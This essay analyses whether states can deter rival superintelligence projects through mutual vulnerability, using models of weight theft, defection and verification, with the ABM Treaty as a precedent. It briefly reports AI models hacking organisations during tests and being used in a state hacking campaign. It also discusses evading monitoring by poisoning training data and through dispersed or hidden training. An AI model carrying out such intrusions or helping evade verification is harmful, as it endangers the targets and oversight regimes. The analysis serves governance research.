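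An unnamed Trump administration official said of the case that if "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. The company had raised $160 million and had contracts with at least three federal agencies. For the theft objection, it matters more that many groups much weaker than Chinese intelligence might not be far behind either.

A case at OpenAI two weeks earlier involved an insider. On 30 September staff found a recording device plugged into a USB port behind a television in a conference room. The FBI arrested an engineer who, according to the criminal complaint, had been near the room half a dozen times that month without permission to use it. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had no indication that he took weights, source code or customer data.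 The complaint doesn't explain what he meant to do with the recordings, and the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty. Whoever planted the device could have captured research methods without access to the weights.

Outsiders have also gained access to a restricted model without stealing its weights. In April 2026 an online group gained unauthorised access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. Lindner, whom Fortune (2026) interviewed about the incident, inferred that China must have got in already if "some random Discord online forum" had. That is a guess, and using a model is different from holding its weights, because the owner can cut off a user but cannot recall a copy.

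No public report describes a foreign government or a gang stealing the weights of a current frontier model. That is only mildly reassuring, because most AI companies don't have to report break-ins and a competent thief would try to leave no trace. According to IAPS, OpenAI suffered a significant breach in 2023 and chose not to tell the authorities because it judged that the attacker was acting alone.

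### Keeping terrorists out while a superpower gets in

Hendrycks makes the main reply to the theft objection by ranking security against terrorists and insiders above security against superpowers. Attackers differ enormously in skill, so a laboratory could build defences that stop gangs and terrorists but not a great power's intelligence service. Such a laboratory would reach SL4 on RAND's scale but go no higher.

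A laboratory could stop a terrorist group long before it could stop a state. The NCSC reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, with incidents across several sectors, but that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and good standard practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. An operation that a great power ranks among its top priorities can draw on far more than software. Brundage mentions a reported cost of about a billion dollars for Stuxnet, and IAPS describes attackers who tamper with equipment before its delivery or read secrets from the electromagnetic emissions of chips. A terrorist group can do little of this.

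The reply does not address the most capable third parties, however. RAND's SL5 is the level meant to stop the best operations of a handful of states, and the bargain is with only one of them. A laboratory that stops at SL4 is also exposed to the others, including any that want to enter the race without paying to develop their own models.

Keeping out weaker attackers while leaving a rival able to get in would require precise defences. RAND describes its classes of attacker as thresholds along a continuum, so there is no natural break between criminals and superpowers. The experts it interviewed also disagreed widely about what it would take to stop the strongest attackers, so a laboratory can't be confident that its defences stop the tenth-best attacker in the world but not the second-best. Because attackers improve every year, the laboratory would also have to keep adding enough protection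 to stop gangs without shutting out its rival.

Instead of leaving its security weak, a laboratory could give its rival private access, such as a monitored connection or a means of shutting the project down. In principle, only the rival could use this access. But other intelligence services would try to exploit it, because it would lead to the most valuable computers in the country. Laboratory staff who knew about it could also misuse it or reveal it to others.

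Proponents can fairly add that a state that stole a frontier model would not want to share it with terrorists and would probably guard its copy, which makes theft by a government less alarming than theft by a gang. But the security would have to be good everywhere, because once several governments have a copy, a terrorist group or its supplier needs to get past only the most careless of them.

### Cheap skill and the line between SL4 and SL5

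The line between SL4 and SL5 depends on top-priority operations being rare, which they are partly because expert hackers are scarce. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks AI is ending that scarcity. He writes in *Scaling Intelligence* that a motivated individual with a frontier model can now carry out an attack that once took an intelligence service. He cites a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which Chinese state hackers had Claude do 80 to 90% of the work against roughly thirty targets. He also cites Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser.

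Later reports support the same conclusion. In June 2026, a US official said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems during an exercise with American intelligence agencies (KIRO 7, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The Next Web (2026) calls this a demonstration of speed and cautions that it is not evidence of an actual breach. That summer, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test (PBS, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*).

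Nguyen still claims more than the NCSC saw in the autumn. The agency found that the tools made attackers faster, more persistent and cheaper to operate, but gave them no new abilities and were noisy enough to detect easily. It warned that detection might become harder if later tools were designed to prioritize stealth. The title of its December publication, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, suggests growing concern. In a top-priority operation, work involving people and equipment, such as recruiting an employee or tampering with a shipment, will probably stay expensive for longer than work involving code.

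Defenders also use AI. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, and Nguyen acknowledges that such models are securing critical software faster than human teams could. But an attacker needs only one way in that the defender has left open, and the NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to favour attackers in the short term.

If widely available skill does get more groups past SL4, a laboratory can adopt measures that now belong to SL5, such as cutting its most sensitive network off from the outside, but these would also keep out the rival. The reply that a project can be closed to terrorists and open to superpowers therefore depends on a gap in ability between them, which AI is probably narrowing. To preserve the bargain, a state would have to leave the project open to its rival and accept more thieves.

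### The odds with five thieves

Suppose that five organisations each have an independent 10% chance of stealing a project's weights in a given year. The chance that all five fail is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance of at least one theft is 41%. If better security shuts out three of them and leaves the other two at 10%, the chance falls to 19%. Over three years, the chance of at least one theft is 79% with five potential thieves and 47% with two.

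The inputs are invented, and 10% may be low for a project that its owner has deliberately left accessible. The milder steps of the escalation ladder work only if the rival has a good chance of getting into the network, and an equally skilled third party would have about the same chance. If each of five thieves had a 50% chance of success within a year, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 97%. If AI instead raised the number of capable groups to twenty and each still had a 10% chance, the figure would be 88%.

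The weakest assumption is that thefts are independent of one another. Laboratories buy much of the same software, and attackers use many of the same tools. Martin reports that Artex has been the most prominent of the recent hacking frameworks, and that the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. A single flaw could therefore let in several thieves at once, and so could a corrupt employee who sells access to several buyers.

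The table compares independent thieves with thieves who share some or all of their opportunities. In every row, each thief has a 10% chance of succeeding each year. In the middle row, a flaw that every thief can use has a 5% chance of appearing each year, and the rest of each thief's chance is independent.

| How the thieves' chances are related | At least one of two succeeds | At least one of five succeeds | All five succeed |
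|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 19% | 41% | 0.001% |
| Partly shared | 15% | 28% | 5% |
| Entirely shared | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Correlation makes a year with any thefts less likely, which helps the proponents, but it makes a year with many thefts much more likely. The chance that all five thieves get the weights in the same year is one in 100,000 if they are independent and one in twenty if they partly share opportunities. The average number of thefts is the same in every row, at one every two years.

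Clustering is an improvement if the main worry is a single rival catching up, but probably not if the worry is terrorists, because five copies in five places are harder to guard than one. One theft can also lead to others, since a thief who keeps the weights on a poorly defended network gives the remaining four an easier target than the original laboratory. The figures in the table don't include this effect.

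### Theft as a brake on the race

A few writers have argued that weak security might do some good. If a rival can steal the winner's model, the winner's lead and its power over the loser won't last long. This makes winning less valuable and losing less frightening, so both sides have less reason to hurry.

*Hot Take*, a short forum post, considers two extremes. If anybody could steal any model, nobody would pay to train one except as philanthropy. The incentive to race would be enormous if theft were impossible, because the first developer to succeed could dominate everyone else. Each improvement in security moves the world towards the second extreme.

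The risk of theft can make deterrence easier by lowering the value of winning the race. A state is deterred from racing only if sabotage works with a probability above V/(V + C), where V is the value of success and C is the loss from being stopped. Suppose sole possession of superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, shared possession is worth 20, and being stopped means a loss of 10. If theft is impossible, sabotage has to work about 91% of the time. If the rival has a 90% chance of stealing the finished model, success is worth 28 on average, and sabotage has to work about 74% of the time. The state that is behind would also have less reason to bomb a project it expected to copy.

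The post also supplies the best evidence against its own argument. When it appeared, OpenAI had just raised $40 billion, even though states could almost certainly steal from the leading laboratories. If the post's argument were right, investors should have stayed away, and the author admits to being confused that they did not. Investors may think theft unlikely, or expect to make their money before it happens. They may also count on customers and data centres that nobody can copy. On any of these explanations, the risk of theft reduces expected returns too little to discourage investment. Spending has kept growing since, as Amazon's plans for 2026 show.

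If the threat of theft does not prevent a race, theft can still leave the leading developer less time for safety testing. AI Lab Watch argues that a developer cannot give safety much priority without falling behind if its research-accelerating models can go straight to competitors. A developer with a six-month lead can spend four months testing a dangerous model and still be first. If a rival copies the weights on the day training ends, the lead is gone, and each month of testing puts the developer a month behind a rival that skips it. The rival also saves the cost of the training run and can use its own chips for the next one.

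Proponents could answer that two equal rivals might agree on a pause more easily than a leader and a follower, since neither has a lead to give up. This is plausible, but it applies only to theft by the rival. The security gap would also let in third parties. A pause would be meaningless unless they joined it too, and a criminal gang cannot. *Hot Take* acknowledges that it leaves out misuse, and that the case for security is much stronger for anyone whose main worry is misuse.

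### Locked weights in an exposed building

The narrow version of exposure avoids most of this, because states keep their weights locked and forgo only bunkers, air defence and the like. Weights are also the easiest part of a project to protect. IAPS calls them "uniquely defensible" because they take up terabytes, far too much for anyone to memorise or pass on in conversation. Brundage adds that hardly anyone needs direct access to them. Even a laboratory's own researchers can mostly work by sending a model questions and receiving answers, through connections that limit the kind and amount of data they carry.

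If a two-terabyte model sits behind a connection that lets out one gigabyte a day, a thief who had taken over the whole connection would need about five and a half years to remove the weights. A gigabyte of text a day is plenty for a research team but not for millions of customers, and RAND notes that commercial models have to be available online, which makes them hard to isolate. A laboratory could therefore most easily isolate the models doing AI research internally, which are also the ones that matter most to the deterrent.

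Judging by nuclear history, mutual vulnerability doesn't require either side to leave its weapons open to theft. For decades the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other, and both still guarded their warheads against thieves. Brundage recalls that the two governments worked closely together to secure nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union was collapsing, because almost nobody benefits from loose ones.

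Some theft would continue. Brundage expects that protecting most research methods would cost too much, since a person can leave the building knowing them and explain them in a sentence or two. An attacker can also imitate a model by training another on its answers (distillation), though Brundage thinks people sometimes overstate how well this works. A third party that obtained the methods would still need the hardware to train its own model, which rules out most gangs but not a rich state.

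The larger harm is to the deterrent, because locking down the weights makes espionage harder and the rival loses much of its view of the project. Covert sabotage might in theory remain possible to some extent, since slow outgoing connections keep the weights from leaving but do not keep corrupted data from coming in, and laboratories bring in huge amounts of training data. But a third party could sabotage a model the same way, and the victim might blame the rival. A laboratory that understood this would start checking incoming data as carefully as outgoing data, and the rival would then lose covert sabotage as an option too.

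The power supply and the building would remain exposed to third parties as well as to the rival. Iran was not party to any bargain over AI when its drones hit the Amazon data centres in the Gulf. By keeping out thieves, the narrow version also rules out the spying and hacking that Delaney wanted to preserve as alternatives to missiles. Inspectors could restore some of the rival's knowledge of the project without giving anyone the weights, but until they arrived, a government that feared the worst about a sealed laboratory would have few ways to interfere without risking war.

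## Whether exposure rewards the first state to defect

Suppose two states agree to leave their AI projects exposed, and one of them secretly hardens its own. It can still disable its rival's project, but the rival can no longer reliably disable its project in return. Each state has a strong incentive to cheat in this way, since proponents themselves describe the prize as dominance over everyone else. States do break agreements of this kind, as the Soviet Union broke the 1972 treaty on missile defence.

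### A game for two states

Each state can leave its AI projects exposed or harden them in secret. The payoffs below are invented, with State A's listed first and State B's second. Each state gets zero if both keep their agreement to stay exposed.

| | B stays exposed | B hardens in secret |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays exposed** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| **A hardens in secret** | 10, −10 | −5, −5 |

State A does better by hardening, whatever state B does. It gets 10 instead of 0 if B stays exposed, and −5 instead of −10 if B hardens. B faces the same choice, so both harden and get −5, although both could have had 0 by staying exposed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which arises whenever each state ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as hardening alone, mutual exposure, mutual hardening, and being the only exposed state.

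Hardening is worth 10 here only because it makes a bid for superintelligence possible. The state in the earlier example gains 100 from sole possession of superintelligence and loses 10 if sabotage stops it, so it holds back only if sabotage works more than about 91% of the time. If sabotage works 95% of the time, a bid is worth −4.5 on average. If some discreet hardening lowers that rate to 85%, the same bid is worth 6.5. When the prize is this large, a little extra protection can be enough to make a bid worthwhile.

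The ranking could be different for a state that doubts it could control a superintelligence. If both states value hardening alone at −2 and the other payoffs are unchanged, each prefers to comply if the other does (game theorists call this an assurance game). But A still has to trust B. If B complies with probability p, staying exposed is worth −10(1 − p) to A and hardening is worth −2p − 5(1 − p), so A should stay exposed only if p is above 5/7, or about 71%.

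Fear of catastrophe may restrain states less than a model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) implies. In the model, once the probability of catastrophe is high enough, no chance of winning would tempt a state to defect. The paper calls this unrealistic, because a state nearly sure of winning could give up some of its advantage to make its project safer, until defecting was attractive again.

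### How likely detection has to be

A rival that discovers the cheating in time can respond. Let q be the probability that it does, G what the cheat gains if it does not, and L what the cheat loses if it does. Cheating is then worth (1 − q)G − qL on average, and complying is worth zero, so a state complies when

qL > (1 − q)G, which is the same as q > G/(G + L).

In the table, G is 10. If the rival responds by hardening too, the cheat gets −5, so L is 5 and q has to exceed two thirds. A harsher response that raised L to 20 would lower the threshold to one third. If instead G rose to 100 and L stayed at 5, the threshold would be 95%.

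In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) solves a similar game for two countries that pause frontier AI development and might secretly resume it. In Gan's example, a country gets 3.2 from an unanswered breakout, 2.5 from mutual restraint and 1.0 from an open race. A country that cheats gains 0.7 if it goes undetected and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so a detection probability of about 32% is enough to deter cheating. The gain is small partly because Gan assumes that a breakout raises the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 20%.

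Gan sets the value of strategic control at 4, which is low if superintelligence means dominance. Putting 40 into the same formulas raises the required probability to 66%. But the required probability never exceeds 70%, however high the value, because a country that gets caught falls back into a contest for the same prize and so also has more to lose. This helps the proponents' case, provided the response does restore the contest.

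Gan also finds a case in which no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. If a race is dangerous enough, a country that discovers a breakout would rather keep waiting than join in, and the other side knows this. MAIM has an advantage here because it threatens sabotage, which might stop the race.

Even when the condition holds, it only makes cheating a bad bet. At Gan's threshold, a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time, and few governments would stake their survival on those odds. False alarms also raise the threshold. If a rival wrongly accuses a compliant state with probability f and punishes it as it would a cheat, q has to exceed (G + fL)/(G + L). With G at 10, L at 5 and a 20% chance of a false accusation, the threshold rises from 67% to 73%.

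### Years for a bunker, months for a network

The chance of detection depends on how long the rival has to look. Breakout time is the time between a state's first step away from an agreement and the point when rivals can no longer stop it.

Building a bunker gives the rival plenty of time to respond before it is finished. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) estimates that burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as an ordinary build and bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Fitting ten times as many chips into a finished bunker would be prohibitively difficult.

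The limit on expansion may be the best reason for a state not to bury its data centres. If an ordinary data centre takes 18 months to build, a buried one takes between 54 and 90. If the largest clusters double in size every year, they will be about 23 times as large after 54 months. The state would have to excavate space for a project more than twenty times the size of any it had run, or finish with a well-protected site that was already obsolete.

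Putting the computers under the sea has similar drawbacks. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could train a model this way on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power), but only under demanding conditions. The project would be easiest to detect during construction, because tracking systems follow the ships that lay the power cables, and few manufacturers can make the pressure vessels.

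Network security is much quicker. The SL5 task force's target is six months, and most of the work would take place indoors. Suppose a rival's intelligence services have a 5% chance each month of discovering either kind of hardening:

| | Burying a data centre | Moving to SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 54 months | 6 months |
| Chance of discovery before completion | 94% | 26% |
| Chance of discovery with three months left to respond | 93% | 14% |
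| Above the two-thirds threshold? | Yes | No |

Assuming an equal monthly chance of detection probably favors the agreement too much, since a large excavation is easier to notice than a change in access rights. However, a rival with spies inside the laboratory would notice when they lost their access, though it might not know whether the cause was a decision to break the treaty or a routine software update.

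A rival can still launch missiles at a project secured to SL5, so a state that has finished moving to SL5 has not, strictly speaking, completed its breakout. It is betting that the rival won't start a war in response to better network security.

Other steps are quicker still. A connection that carries one gigabit a second can copy a two-terabyte model to a vault in under five hours. An agreement could hardly forbid backups, since every competent company keeps them, but each one makes deleting or corrupting the original less useful. A secret advance in algorithms requires no change to the building and can shorten the time between the last warning and superintelligence.

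The time available for a response may also shrink while both sides comply. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind the leader needs 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumes work at the start of a pause. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that waits a year before cheating needs 8.6 months, and one that waits two years needs 5.7. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs 4.4 months if it cheats at the start of the pause.

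As warning times get shorter, the agreement needs more monitoring, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months, or after 10.9 if each side needs two months to restart its programme after an alarm. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this point to 31.8 months, and doubling it means the agreement never starts. The inputs are illustrative, but an agreement that restricted concrete but not the supply of chips would have the same problem. The proponents want their agreement to last for some years.

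### What a rival can observe

In his commentary for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons why states may misjudge each other's progress.

States monitoring a rival's AI projects may watch the wrong things. Chips, computing power and data centres are relatively easy to count, but progress also depends on algorithms, model architectures and efficient use of data. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having spent much less than American developers of frontier models, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, and observing DeepSeek's facilities would have done little to prepare them.

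Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts that could outpace any monitoring system. Development is spread across many organisations, with at least a dozen frontier laboratories in the United States alone, some working at several sites. An intelligence service therefore has a lot to watch, and a state that cheats has many places to put the important work.

Arnold's last concern is the spying itself. A state that steals information to check on a rival can also use it to catch up, and the rival can't easily tell which purpose the spying serves. The rival may also plant false information to make its project look less advanced than it is. Arnold notes that botched spy missions nearly caused dangerous escalation during the Cold War, even though both sides tolerated some spying.

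These problems make cheating less likely to be caught and false accusations more likely. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile advanced chips for a national cloud service and mistaking this for an attempt to build superintelligence. If the United States then sabotaged the project, China would be punished as if it had cheated, without having gained any of the benefits of cheating.

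The compliance condition also has to hold for each state separately. Arnold thinks American laboratories are easier to penetrate than Chinese ones, which have close ties to a government with few limits on domestic surveillance. Suppose China would detect American hardening 80% of the time, and the United States would detect Chinese hardening 50% of the time. With a threshold of two thirds, the United States has reason to comply but China does not. The United States can work this out, which leaves it little reason to comply either. Chinese companies release many of their models openly, which gives outsiders some view of their progress, but they can stop at any time.

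Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Any racing state may miss a rival's breakthrough, and one that has kept a promise to stay exposed will also have left its own project open to attack when it finds out.

### Training in many places at once

A data centre is a good target for deterrence because it holds so much of a project. A developer could change that by spreading training over several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run on 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger run, drawing 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it predicts that developers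 will build multi-gigawatt sites first.

The obstacle used to be communication, because chips in conventional training exchange results constantly, which requires extremely fast connections. Newer methods let each group of chips work alone for a while before sharing a summary of what it has learned. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind trained a model with 12 billion parameters (weights) across four regions of the United States, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing links between data centres can roughly provide. In simulations with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for a conventional method.

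The researchers also deliberately caused hardware failures. Training continued after they took out whole groups of chips, which rejoined when they came back online. Google wanted to cope with ordinary breakdowns, but a project that trained this way would also cope better with sabotage. In tests on Google's Gemma 4 models, the average benchmark score was 64.1%, only slightly below the 64.4% for conventional training. A 12-billion-parameter model is far smaller than a frontier model, and larger runs may be harder to spread out.

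Modest dispersal could undo the deterrent. Suppose an attack on any one site succeeds 95% of the time, each attack is independent, and the project survives unless all its sites are lost. A state that would gain 100 if its project survived and lose 10 if it were sabotaged is deterred only if sabotage works at least 91% of the time. One site meets that threshold, but with two sites the chance of successful sabotage falls to 90%, and with twelve it falls to 54%. This exaggerates the benefit of dispersal, because a project that has lost eleven of its twelve sites will be very slow. Still, destroying most of a dozen large data centres would be close to war.

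To hide a training run entirely, a developer would have to split it across many small clusters. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates what a determined developer could do with clusters of no more than 16 H100-equivalents each, linked by ordinary internet connections. With 34 clusters, costing $31 million in hardware, it could perform 10^25 operations within about two years. That is the level at which the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties. Reaching 10^26, the threshold in California's law, would take 4,706 clusters and $3.8 billion.

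That is cheap for a state, but the efficiency losses are severe. Rahman estimates that the run of 10^26 operations would produce a model only as good as one trained centrally with about a fifth as much computing. The estimates also extrapolate far beyond the largest published run of this type, Covenant-72B, which used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly a two-hundredth of the California threshold. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the largest completed internet-based runs at about a thousandth of the computing behind frontier models. The computing used in internet-based runs was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, but Epoch AI doubted that they would catch up this decade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), by contrast, warns that frontier training could become hard to detect within a decade if the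 methods keep scaling.

An investigator would struggle to find the small clusters from outside. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that even a site drawing 10 megawatts, which an electricity company can see, looks much like a factory, a large hospital or a university campus. Rahman thinks watching internet traffic would probably fail too, since each cluster could use less bandwidth than an average American household has. Tracking chips and rewarding whistleblowers would work better, and a longer run gives people more chances to report it.

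Chip tracking might still miss many chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States and China could together locate 98.5% of existing chips. Epoch AI counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide in late 2025, so the missing 1.5% would be about 235,000, compared with about 300,000 in each of the largest data centres at the time. A discussion of the plan, *Additional research for Plan A*, cites a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, without accounting for the chance of detection.

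For now, a state that wanted to defect by dispersing its AI project would do better to use several large, visible sites than thousands of hidden ones. It could also plausibly claim that it was only protecting itself against power cuts.

### What defection costs the defector

The proponents have three replies, all of which work well against bunkers. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a state could sabotage a rival's bunker during the years it takes to build, or threaten something unrelated to AI until construction stopped. The unnamed defender of the paper who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article thinks one state could enforce this part of the bargain alone, by threatening any large underground data centre that a rival began.

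A rival that threatened to attack a fortified site during construction would have to make the threat early, perhaps years before the site contained any chips. The owner could say that it was fortifying the site because it was worried about drones, as the United Arab Emirates is. And if a state instead moves its weights, tightens its network or changes its training software, there is no construction site to attack.

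Hendrycks and Khoja also expect hardening to reveal a state's intentions, which could justify "sober next steps" by others. Hardening reveals less when peaceful states often do it too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival is bidding for dominance, and that 90% of states making such a bid would build a bunker, but only 2% of other states would. Seeing a bunker should then raise the estimate from 10% to 83%. But if 90% of bidders would adopt very strong network security, and half of other states would too because they fear thieves, seeing it should raise the estimate only to 17%, which is a weak basis for bombing the rival.

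A state that promises to leave its AI projects exposed still faces theft. Defection in practice also comes by degrees. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a range from refusing a particular inspection to training a forbidden model in a secret data centre. A rival will not bomb a laboratory over one refused inspection, so the penalty for each small step is small. If a state gains 1 from a step that goes undetected and loses 0.1 from one that is detected, the rival has to detect about 91% of such steps to discourage them.

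The third reply is that hardening is expensive, and Delaney notes that the cost might give China time to catch up with the United States. Several hundred billion dollars is a lot to spend on an underground site, but Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, and a state could keep training above ground while it dug. Spreading training across existing sites would cost far less if Google's results hold for larger models, and spare copies of the weights cost almost nothing.

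### A threat in place of concrete

A state can also defect without hardening anything, by committing in advance to massive retaliation for any maiming attack, as Wildeford and Delaney suggest the United States could.

The compliance condition does not solve this problem, because it assumes that a cheating state hides what it is doing and that its rival can take away the gain once it discovers the cheating. A state has to announce a threat of retaliation for it to work, so its rival learns of it immediately. But the protection is already in place by then, which leaves no breakout time in which to intervene.

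The threat to retaliate protects a project only if the rival believes it. Suppose retaliation would do the rival 1,000 units of harm, and letting the project finish would do it 100. If an attack would certainly stop the project, the rival should hold back once it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 10%. If letting the project finish would do it 500 units of harm, the threshold rises to 50%. The proponents think superintelligence in a rival's hands threatens a state's survival, and a government that agreed with them might attack despite the threat. Credibility also varies between states. Delaney observes that many of China's past "final warnings" had few consequences.

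Retaliation also requires knowing whom to retaliate against. A state can easily tell who launched a missile but may not be able to tell who corrupted a training run, so the threat of retaliation protects a project well against open attack and poorly against covert sabotage. Tighter network security protects well against covert sabotage but poorly against open attack. If the SL5 task force meets its target, a state that combined tighter security with the threat of retaliation could cover most of the escalation ladder in about six months, without any new construction.

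The rival could still respond in ways short of an attack, such as sanctions, export controls or pressure on other interests. It could also make the same threat about its own data centres. Both projects would then be safe from open attack as long as each side believed the other's threat, and both states would be free to race.

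## Whether a national security establishment would accept exposure

The best reason to think that defence officials might agree to leave something valuable unprotected is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave most of their people without a defence against each other's nuclear missiles. The treaty lasted 30 years, much longer than MAIM's proponents need their arrangement to last. But the officials' reasons for accepting it only partly carry over to AI.

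### What each side gave up in 1972

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building missile defences for their whole territory. Each could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area each, so the Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow and the United States kept a site in North Dakota. Both gave up interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. They also agreed to put any new early-warning radars on the edges of their territory, facing outward, because a large radar in the interior might be able to guide interceptors.

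Each country would check on the other from a distance, largely by satellite, and neither could hide things to make this harder. Either could leave the agreement on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests".

Under the treaty, both countries could continue their research, test fixed, land-based systems at agreed ranges, fortify their missile silos, and catch each other's spies. The treaty is therefore a precedent for the narrow version of exposure at most. Even that comparison is generous, because the two governments exposed their cities and not their weapons. Neither had to leave a bomb factory open to the other's agents, which is closer to what the broad version would require of an AI laboratory.

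### Why the Pentagon went along

*Negotiating Primacy* (2025) questions the usual explanation for why the United States agreed to limit missile defences, which is that American officials came to see mutual vulnerability as a source of stability. That was true of the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which thought missile defences would upset the balance with Moscow and wanted to ban them as soon as possible. But the Pentagon's leaders wanted missile defences, and accepted limits for other reasons.

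In March 1969 President Nixon announced Safeguard, a system planned for twelve sites. It barely survived the Senate that August, when the vice president broke a 50–50 tie. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi 2010) shows that many people inside the government also doubted it would work. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told Nixon of an Army analysis in which the first phase saved only 20 American missiles from an all-out Soviet attack. In April 1970 Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, warned that Safeguard would meet its technical specifications but contribute very little militarily.

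*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) reports that Melvin Laird and David Packard, who ran the Pentagon, believed American electronics would eventually produce a much better missile defence than the Soviets could build. By late 1969 they had concluded Congress would not pay for twelve sites, so they began to favour a treaty that would limit the Soviets to as few sites as Congress would allow the United States. When it later seemed that Congress might fund four, they asked for four American sites to every Soviet one. Nixon and Kissinger eventually settled for equal numbers.

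Laird and Packard could accept the ABM Treaty because it did not restrict research and had an exit clause, which Pentagon and White House officials had insisted on over the arms controllers' objections. They saw the treaty as a way to restrain the Soviets until Congress was more willing to support missile defense, while the arms controllers saw it as a permanent ban.

The Soviet Union had its own reasons to limit missile defences. It already had a system around Moscow, and *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (Burr, 2000) reports that by the time talks began in 1969 it had decided it did not want a race. Its chief delegate worried that even a thin American defence might grow into one that made a first strike possible.

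The Senate approved the treaty with only two votes against. Safeguard's one site, in North Dakota, became fully operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to shut it down. By then the system had cost more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars.

So a defence establishment accepted vulnerability when the defence worked badly, the legislature would not fund it, and hawks could see the agreement as a pause. A ban on burying data centres might meet all three conditions, since bunkers are slow to build, very expensive and hard to expand. Officials may not mind giving up bunkers they were never going to build. Protecting model weights is different because it costs much less and probably works much better.

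The exit clause would also be more dangerous for AI. Safeguard took six and a half years to go from announcement to full operation at a single site. If either country had given six months' notice, the other would have had years to respond before a national shield was ready. But a state leaving an AI agreement could have its new defences running by the day it left, if the SL5 task force meets its six-month target.

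Hawks in both countries also won a concession. Krepon, a historian of arms control, recalls in *Killing the ABM Treaty* that the companion agreement on offensive weapons was deliberately left loose enough for both sides to put several warheads on each missile. The number of warheads then rose steeply. Agencies asked to accept exposure might similarly demand unrestricted freedom to develop better sabotage techniques. The proponents already want states to improve these techniques, but every improvement would make the exposed projects more vulnerable than when the agreement began.

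### A radar in Siberia

In 1983 the United States spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, it was almost 3,000 miles from the Soviet Union's northeastern border, though the ABM treaty allowed such radars only on the country's periphery.

The Soviet Union built the Krasnoyarsk radar where it did to save money. Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) draws on the account of two former Soviet arms control experts, who describe a gap in the country's early-warning coverage to the northeast. Permitted sites such as Norilsk had harsh weather and no infrastructure to support construction. The defence minister and the General Staff chose an easier place inland and prepared a cover story that the radar would track objects in space.

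In December 1986 a Soviet official, Katayev (1986), conceded in an internal note that the radar contradicted the treaty. Moscow did not change its public account. It then offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*). The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, did not admit to a clear violation until October 1989. Workers began dismantling the radar the following spring (Los Angeles Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990).

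This case gives defenders of arms control some support, because the other side saw the violation, the treaty survived, and the violator eventually undid it. But the process took about seven years, even though the building was easy to photograph. Proponents of MAIM think the step from fully automated research to superintelligence might take months.

The Soviet military broke the treaty for convenience, but American hardliners took the violation as preparation for fighting a nuclear war. Similarly, an AI laboratory will always have ordinary reasons to tighten its security, but a suspicious rival may not believe those are the real reasons.

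### Star Wars and the withdrawal

President Reagan had announced his own missile defence programme in March 1983. Critics called the Strategic Defense Initiative "Star Wars" because it relied on technologies that did not yet exist. His officials argued that the treaty's wording permitted tests of some of these technologies, and the Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* notes that the Siberian radar had strengthened their case for going ahead. The technology was too immature to test or deploy, so the treaty was still in place when Reagan left office. Meanwhile the United States continued the research that Laird and Packard had been careful to protect.

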